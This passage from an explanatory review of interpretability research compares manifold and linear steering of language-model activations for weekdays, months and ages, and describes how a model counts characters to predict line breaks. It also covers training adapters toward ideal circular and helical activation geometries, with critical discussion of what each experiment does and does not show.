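A score of 1 means every point lies on the manifold path. A straight line can still score well if that path is nearly straight. On the ideal circle, a line from Monday to Tuesday scores about 0.92, and a line from Monday to Thursday scores about 0.19.

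| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Distance correlation, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R², pullback path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R², straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

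Manifold steering had about a third of the energy of linear steering on every task. For weekdays, both methods stayed fairly close to the behavior manifold on average. Linear steering's energy of 0.93 over 50 points corresponds to a typical overlap of 98%, compared with 99% for manifold steering. The gap is larger for ages, with 76% for linear steering and 90% for manifold steering. The energy of the model's unmodified answers, which also scatter around the curve, would be a useful additional baseline.

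The two methods differ in their paths and in how much of the activation they overwrite. Linear steering replaces the whole activation, while manifold steering replaces only its first 64 principal components and keeps the rest. This shouldn't matter for weekdays and letters, because there are so few prompts that the 64 components capture all the variation between them. For ages, with 909 prompts, the difference could give manifold steering an advantage.

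The pullback is the more surprising result, because the search began on a straight line and ended closer to the curve. Two details make the scores harder to interpret. The R² measures only the few directions in which the manifold path extends, so the new path can deviate in other directions without lowering the score. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also added a small penalty that kept the activation vector's length close to that of the endpoints. A straight line through the inside of a curve tends to have shorter vectors in the middle, so the penalty itself could push the path outwards. The weekday search reached 0.77 without this penalty.

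### Three definitions of a short path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three procedures as ways of finding the shortest path, each with a different definition of length. The general formula for the length of a path π is

L = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

where π′ is the direction and speed of movement and the matrix G sets the cost of moving in each direction at each point. Their three choices of G are:

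| Metric | Formula | What makes a path long |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | G = I | straight-line distance |
| Density | G = I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β) | passing through regions with few natural activations |
| Pullback | G = JᵀgJ + εI | changing the output a lot |

In the flat metric, I is the identity matrix. A given step has the same length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line, as in linear steering.

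In the density metric, e^(−E(h)) is high where natural activations are common and close to zero where they are rare. (Here E is the energy of a single activation h, not of a whole path.) Suppose e^(−E(h)) is 1 on the ring and 0 elsewhere, with α = 0.99 and β = 0.01. The metric's multiplier is then 1 on the ring and 100 elsewhere. Length scales with the square root of the multiplier, so each step off the ring counts as ten. The arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 units long. The straight line is 1.95 units long, but its length under the metric is about 19.5, so the shortest path follows the ring.

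In the pullback metric, J records how much each output probability responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation, and g measures distances between outputs. A path is short if the output changes little along it, even if the activation moves far. The small number ε gives some length to movements that have no effect on the output.

These definitions give the methods a common theory, but the language-model experiments did not search for shortest paths under the density or pullback metric. Instead, manifold steering followed the spline's coordinates, and the pullback search matched a target the researchers had already chosen.

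Requiring the output to stay on the behavior manifold changes which path is shortest. Without that requirement, if the model is certain of each day, the shortest path from "Monday" to "Thursday" is teleportation, which shifts probability directly from one to the other. The path through Tuesday and Wednesday is three times as long. An experiment on a simulated car, described below, confirms that the requirement matters. When the target could take the direct route through output space, the recovered path left the activation manifold.

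### Grids, cylinders and a simulated car

The model could have learned the order of weekdays and ages from its training text. To test layouts it couldn't have seen, Wurgaft and colleagues used the 5-by-5 grid and 9-by-9 cylinder of arbitrary words described earlier. The model had to predict a possible next word in the walk, and on the cylinder it put over 80% of its probability on valid neighbours.

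Distances along the activation manifold correlated at 0.99 with distances along the behavior manifold, for both the grid and the cylinder. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well, at 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Steering along one coordinate of the grid moved the output across columns within the same row, and steering along the other moved it across rows within the same column. Linear steering again caused jumps.

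This is evidence that one can control the two dimensions separately. The researchers supplied the surface's coordinates, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses rows and columns or, say, the two diagonals.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B weekday questions with offsets of up to 20 and grouped the activations by offset size. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around each of the first three rings moved the model's answer through the days in order, with the probability more spread out for larger offsets. The second dimension of this surface therefore seems to track the model's uncertainty.

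The simulated car comes from Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The researchers trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame from the previous frame and an action. The network's activations for different car positions form a curve that folds back on itself. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behavior manifold, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances.

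The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the researchers calculated the "behavior" from the activations instead of using the network's output. Each position's probability came from the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position. Two curves built from the same activations are likely to match. The pullback result has the same problem. The recovered paths lay 0.29 from the activation manifold on average, compared with 2.22 for straight lines, but reproducing a full set of distances to known points almost forces an activation back to its original place.

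The decoded video frames are better evidence, since they come from the network itself. Steering along the manifold moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering along the straight line made it blur or appear in an ambiguous place before it jumped to the end.

### From successful steering to the model's own computation

Wurgaft and colleagues regard the steering experiments as evidence that the geometry plays a causal role. The interventions do show that activations at layer 28 affect the output, but this was hardly in doubt, since only a few layers follow. That effect does not establish whether the model's computation depends on the shape of the curve.

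Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary for general readers, attributes the match between the two rings to a common cause, since both are "downstream of the training data". A common cause could explain why the distances correlate when nothing is steered. It can't explain why changing the activation changes the output, but that effect might require only a simple connection between each day's activation and the day's name.

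A network with no ring can teleport too. One example represents the seven days by seven directions at right angles to one another, so every pair of days is equally far apart. Each day's score is 10 times the activation's position along that day's direction, and all other words together score 3, as before. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Monday and Thursday each get a probability of 46%, and Tuesday and Wednesday each get 0.3%.

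Suppose an experimenter draws one curve through the seven activations in calendar order and another through the seven outputs in the same order. Steering along the first curve should give ordered transitions and low energy. Searching for activations that produce the ordered outputs should lead back to points near the original seven. Both results would also be expected if the curves followed alphabetical order.

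Unlike the network without a ring, Llama-3.1-8B does represent the weekdays in a ring. But the steering results would be stronger evidence about geometry if they included a curve that visits the same centroids in a scrambled order, especially for the tasks where the researchers supplied the order themselves. If the true shape matters, the scrambled curve should have a higher energy, whereas in the network without a ring its energy would be the same.

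The results for ages also show that correlated distances alone don't establish that the two methods find the same path. The two curves for ages have nearly perfectly correlated distances, yet the pullback R² is only 0.47. The search may have been too coarse. A path from 36 to 91 passes 54 other ages, but the search used only 20 points and ten control points. If the activations also circle every two or ten years, as number representations often do, a path with so few control points couldn't follow every turn.

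The tasks also make it easy for steering to succeed. The steered concept is the word the model is about to output, so the concept's order appears directly in the output probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing refusal, sycophancy and persuasion, where the link between a concept and the next token is much less direct.

This is also why the late ring is compatible with base-10 addition at layer 18. Changing the activation at layer 28 replaces one finished answer, such as February, with another. This intervention would work equally well whether the model computed February by adding numbers or by rotating around a ring of twelve months. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes the addition mechanism as operating on manifolds, but those manifolds are the circles for ordinary numbers, not the ring that manifold steering follows.

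### Steering earlier in the network

Gupta and colleagues also tested steering before the model has worked out its answer. On the same weekday questions, they moved the activation at the token that names the starting day. This gave the intended answer roughly 70% of the time up to about layer 14, but had stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the final position failed until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. This shift in where steering works fits the earlier evidence that the model combines the day and the offset at around layer 18.

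Steering in an early layer didn't produce the same smooth transitions. When steering moved round the ring in layer 2 at a constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days.

They also measured how strongly a small movement at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. They used the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of a movement along the ring was 3.7 times as large between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral-7B but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. With the prompts that Wurgaft's team had used, the ratio in Llama-3.1-8B was similar, at 3.6.

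The insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel. Gupta and colleagues interpret this pattern as seven separate states rather than one continuous variable. They rely on earlier findings that small changes tend to have little effect near natural activations, with sharp boundaries further away.

When the researchers removed all weekday words from the output before measuring the changes, the pattern became weaker but kept its seven peaks. This suggests that the steps don't arise only because the model's vocabulary has seven separate words for the days. Most of the prompts were also ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", where the model had no reason to name a day next.

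A further experiment tested whether a point between two days represents a time of day. The researchers gave the model a sentence like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the Wednesday activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a different direction, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", made the prediction about an hour later or almost two hours earlier. The model therefore has a representation of the time of day that affects its predictions, but that representation isn't on the ring.

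These findings are consistent with the measurements at layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues also saw smooth changes. They suggest that the changes are smooth there because the steering happens so close to the output. With few layers left, an activation halfway between two days produces roughly halfway scores, but after steering at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can push the activation towards one day or the other.

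The evidence for separate states has limits too. The researchers note that nobody fully understands what causes the insensitive regions or knows whether they reliably mark natural activations. They tested only weekdays and left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### Steering beliefs and images

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. To predict the next number, the model has to infer the distribution's mean and spread, both of which have real intermediate values. The researchers treat these inferred values as the model's beliefs and found that they lie on curved manifolds.

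This set-up allows a sharper test than the weekdays do, because one can try to change the mean and check whether the spread stays the same. Linear steering changed both. Steering along the curve kept the output in the right family of distributions.

An invented example shows how a straight path might cause this. Suppose the model has seen numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 50, and we steer it towards a mean of 700 with the same standard deviation. If the halfway activation makes it predict an equal mixture of the two distributions, the mean is 500, as intended, but the standard deviation is √(50² + 200²), or about 206. An activation that represents a mean of 500 would keep the standard deviation at 50.

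An independent reproduction on Llama-3.2 1B found the same difference between straight and curved steering, although the curve preserved the spread over only part of the range. Even with the original code, the reproduction did not match one numerical result, which measures how well probes for nearby means predict the probe for an untested mean. A notebook by Antonin Peronnet, also called *The Shape of Beliefs*, repeats the study and extends the steering to data on 90 cities and their monuments.

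These experiments still steer a quantity that appears directly in the output, and the model uses the mean for little besides predicting the next number. But the objection that points between the centroids have no meaning does not apply here, because a mean of 500 is as real as one of 300.

Evidence from image generators suggests that curvature matters more the further one steers. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares linear steering with a learned curve for attributes such as hair curliness and facial expression. The curve's predicted changes in activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the actual changes, compared with 0.37 for the linear method. Over the full range of an attribute, the non-linear part accounted for 25% of the learned curve's variation for curliness and 14% for expression. This share was smaller over shorter ranges, so a straight line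 can be a good approximation for a small adjustment even when the full path bends.

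## Training a network toward an ideal geometry

The steering experiments changed only a network's activations during a run, whereas Todd and colleagues changed the weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B until some of its activations lay closer to an ideal shape, using a loss that did not depend on the model's answers, and then checked whether the answers had improved. Their two tasks were month arithmetic and predicting where a line of text ends. Researchers at Anthropic had already studied the second task in a different model.

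### How a language model counts characters

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model has to determine whether the next word fits on the line, although its input consists of tokens and contains no character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In their main example, the text wraps at 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long and ends with "also called". Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46 characters, but adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so if the next word is "aluminum", the model should predict a newline first.

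The researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't prove that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for every count. On a straight line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the vector for 150 would need to be much longer than the vector for 1. Separate directions would require 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through a few dimensions separates neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors at a similar length. The separation is imperfect, since probes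 trained to identify the exact count are typically off by about 5.

Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve together. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens since the last newline by an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. In the first layer, each head's output lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

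The researchers first looked for the mechanism with probes and patching alone. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They found the mechanism after examining features from a sparse dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder. Ten of these features divide the curve into overlapping ranges of counts.

### Comparing the count with the line width

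The model represents the line width on a similar curve, at the newline tokens. To compare the two, it uses attention. The amount that a head copies from an earlier position depends on a dot product,

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where x is the current activation, y is the earlier one, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that belong to the head. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The score is therefore highest just before the line is full. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but after a boundary head's matrices it reaches almost 1, as Gurnee and colleagues report. A random head in the same layer produces almost no such pattern.

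An idealised example shows why the curve needs several dimensions. Suppose that the model represents counts and widths as angles on a circle with period 200, and that a head's score peaks when 5 characters remain. The second row of the table adds a circle with period 50 and averages the two scores.

| Characters remaining | 5 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, period 200 only | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 |
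| Score, both periods | 1 | 0.63 | −0.15 | 0.50 |

With only the large circle, the head barely distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 15. The small circle sharpens the score's peak, but it also makes the score rise again to a second, lower peak further away. Gurnee and colleagues observed this kind of rebound in Claude and showed that it is expected when many distinguishable points share a few dimensions. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the score would be the product of the two numbers, which has no peak where they match.

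A single boundary head can give nearly the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a true line ending above another position 91% of the time.

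### Interventions on the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the six-dimensional subspace by setting its contents to zero. This greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect otherwise. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by replacing the activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. Making this change only within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to control whether the model broke the line. A similar substitution in a two-dimensional subspace for the remaining characters also worked.

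These interventions show that the model uses the subspaces. They provide less evidence about the curve, because every substituted value is an average of real activations and there is no straight path for comparison. The substitutions also used only one prompt.

The researchers also tested whether they could predict a mistake. They noticed that some counting heads also attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 79%. Of the 180 two-character sequences they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. The more a sequence distracted the counting heads, the more it tended to affect the prediction. This is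 good evidence for the role of these heads, since a description of the curve alone wouldn't predict which symbols cause errors.

Similar curves exist in other models. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare the current position with a target length, for instance when the model is told to write a ten-word sentence. They also gave the model strings of equal length and replaced the activations at the closing delimiters with those from shorter strings. The model then predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. This intervention shows where the model stores the target length, but the evidence for the matching curves is observational. The paper isn't an independent replication of the Claude study, because two of its three authors worked on both.

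### A loss on shape alone

Todd and colleagues took such descriptions as training targets. They froze Llama-3.1-8B's weights and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to selected weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts an adapter to make the right answer more probable. Geometric training minimises

L = L_mean + λ L_spread

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term moves the centroids. If v is a value such as an offset of 6, m_v is the average position of the activations for that value, and t_v is the target position, then

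L_mean = average over v of ‖m_v − t_v‖² / r₀²

where r₀ is the typical distance of the original model's centroids from their common centre. The second term controls how widely individual activations scatter around their centroids:

L_spread = (σ/σ₀ − τ)²

Here σ is the typical scatter, σ₀ is its value before training, and τ is the desired ratio between them.

For months, the targets are circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, for the starting month and for the offset. Fourier probes trained on plain addition supply the planes. Since the orientation of a circle is arbitrary, the researchers used Procrustes alignment to rotate or reflect each ideal circle onto the original model's centroids once, before training. The target is then

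t_v = centre + 1.45 r₀ Q u_v

where u_v is the ideal point for v on a circle of radius 1 and Q is the rotation or reflection. The adapter therefore has to tidy an arrangement that already exists, not build a new one.

The best version set τ to 1.25, a target of 25% more scatter in the activations than before. But the circles also grew by 45%, so the target scatter fell by about 14% relative to the radius. Removing the scatter term made little difference when the loss moved only centroids, but it cut accuracy from about 69% to 45% when the loss pulled every prompt's activation to its target, because all the activations for a value collapsed towards one point.

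The adapter changes the MLP in layer 4, while the loss is computed at the final position in layer 18. For "six months after August", the loss uses labels for the two inputs but not the sum (14) or the answer (February), so the training is unsupervised only with respect to the answer.

### Results on months

The researchers trained the network on the 210 questions with sums up to 24 and tested it on all 1,074 questions with sums up to 96. One question near the top of that range is "What month is ninety months after June?"

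| | All sums | 2–24 (trained) | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, best adapter | 71.9% | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, same adapter as geometric | 54.3% | 100% | 68.2% | 30.7% |
| Geometric training | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

The 71.9% and 73.3% come from the best configuration of each method, which favours both. When the researchers chose configurations by their accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8% overall. They also compared 85 pairs of adapters matched for size and location. Geometric training did better overall in 61 pairs, and better on sums above 36 in 73 pairs. It is therefore safer to conclude that the methods perform equally well on the task as a whole, though there is some evidence that geometric training generalises further beyond its training range.

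Two controls show that the target has to be right. Training towards the same circles in random planes gave 28.4%. Keeping the correct planes but shuffling which value is assigned to each point gave 10.2%, far below the original model. The manifold steering experiments lacked this kind of scrambled-order test.

Other sensible targets also helped. Enlarging the original model's arrangement of centroids without making it circular gave 61.9%, spacing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5%, and training a linear probe to read out each value directly gave 45.9%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from separating the values of the right variables more clearly, with a further gain from the ideal circles.

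The strangest result is that supervising only the circle of period 2 was enough to reach 63.0%. That circle specifies only whether the month's number and the offset are odd or even, which can't determine the answer, so training on it must have improved other parts of the representation. Supervising more than six periods did worse than supervising period 2 alone, so a fuller description of the geometry isn't necessarily a better target.

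### Putting the cleaner circles back

Ordinary fine-tuning also sharpened the circles, although its loss had no term for them. At layer 18, the R² of the sum's activations fitted to ideal circles rose by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and by about 0.04 for other periods. A natural explanation is that sharper circles cause better answers.

Todd and colleagues tested this by running the original and trained models on the same prompt. At layer 18, they replaced the original model's coordinates in the supervised planes with the trained model's, then ran the rest of the original model. If those planes were responsible for the improvement, accuracy should have approached 73.3%. It rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they patched a random subspace of the same size. Patching in coordinates from the model with ordinary fine-tuning worked no better.

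The researchers then looked for the directions that do account for the improvement. For every prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's. They then used singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find the directions in which the activations differed most. The table shows accuracy after patching only those directions.

| Source of the patch | 1 direction | 16 directions | 64 directions | Trained model itself |
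|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric training | 49.2% | 68.9% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Random directions | 36.4% | 36.5% | 37.2% | – |

Sixteen directions recover 88% of the gain from geometric training and 82% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. To find out what these directions contain, the researchers replaced their values with averages from the geometrically trained model. Averages over prompts with the same sum gave 60.5%, compared with 22.2% for the same offset and 20.7% for the same starting month. The useful content is therefore mainly the sum, although the offset explains more of the variance in the differences (64%, against 44% for the sum).

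So training on the circles for the two inputs produced a cleaner sum outside the supervised planes. The order of the computation may explain why this worked when the patch failed. The layer-18 activation already contains the sum, so the MLP that combines the inputs has presumably already run, and restoring clean inputs there would be too late. The adapter acts at layer 4, so it can improve the inputs before the MLP uses them. If this is right, the failed patch isn't evidence against base-10 addition. A sharper test would patch the input circles just before the MLP, or the circles for the sum just after it.

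The successful patches also help explain why the original model often forms the right sum and then gives the wrong month, as Feucht and colleagues had found. The later layers, unchanged, answer most questions correctly when given a cleaner sum. The original sum is probably present but too noisy for these layers to convert reliably, whereas the earlier finding had seemed to put the fault in the layers themselves.

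Todd and colleagues regard their results as a "functional validation" of the earlier accounts. The results do seem to validate the choice of variables and periods, because the wrong planes and the wrong order made the model worse. But they don't show that the improvement depends on the circles in the supervised planes, since patching those circles changed almost nothing.

### Training on a helix

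For line breaks, Todd and colleagues first checked that Llama-3.1-8B has a curve like the one in Claude. At layer 5, three principal components capture 96.8% of the variance between the averages for each count. Two of them trace a circle, and the third rises almost steadily. The target for a count v was therefore a helix,

u_v = (cos(2πv/155), sin(2πv/155), v/155)

which they aligned to the original centroids and scaled as before. It completes one turn every 155 characters. They trained on text wrapped to widths of up to 150 and tested on widths up to 300. The error is the number of characters by which the model's first predicted newline misses the right place, allowing for the length of the next word.

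| | Mean error (characters) | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Geometric training | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Geometric training nearly halved the error, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced it further while barely changing the helix. Good performance evidently does not require a shape closer to the ideal. Most of the gap between the two methods arose when the model had seen only a few lines of text. With five or more earlier lines, their errors differed by about 0.4 characters.

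The evidence for the particular shape is weaker here than for months. Training a probe to read out the count directly gave an error of 7.9, close to the helix's 7.3. Even a helix in a random three-dimensional subspace reduced the error to 10.6.

The original model also doesn't seem to rely mainly on the supervised coordinates. Deleting them had little effect at the widths used in training, whereas deleting the top three principal components raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Consistent with this, patching the trained model's helix coordinates into the original model reduced its error only from 13.5 to 12.9. This time, no small set of directions at layer 5 accounted for the gain. Patching the 64 directions that changed most had no effect, and patching 1,024 of the 4,096 recovered about 68% of the gain.

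Geometric training on line breaks also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on the GSM8K maths problems from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on line breaks left both scores almost unchanged, as did geometric training on months.

Todd and colleagues hope that geometric training will be most useful where correct outputs are scarce or hard to specify, as in models of biological data. Both their tasks, however, have plentiful correct answers and a mechanism other researchers had already described. In a new domain, researchers would first have to find the right variable, layer and shape, and the period-2 result suggests that even with a good description of the geometry, they won't know in advance which parts of it to train on.
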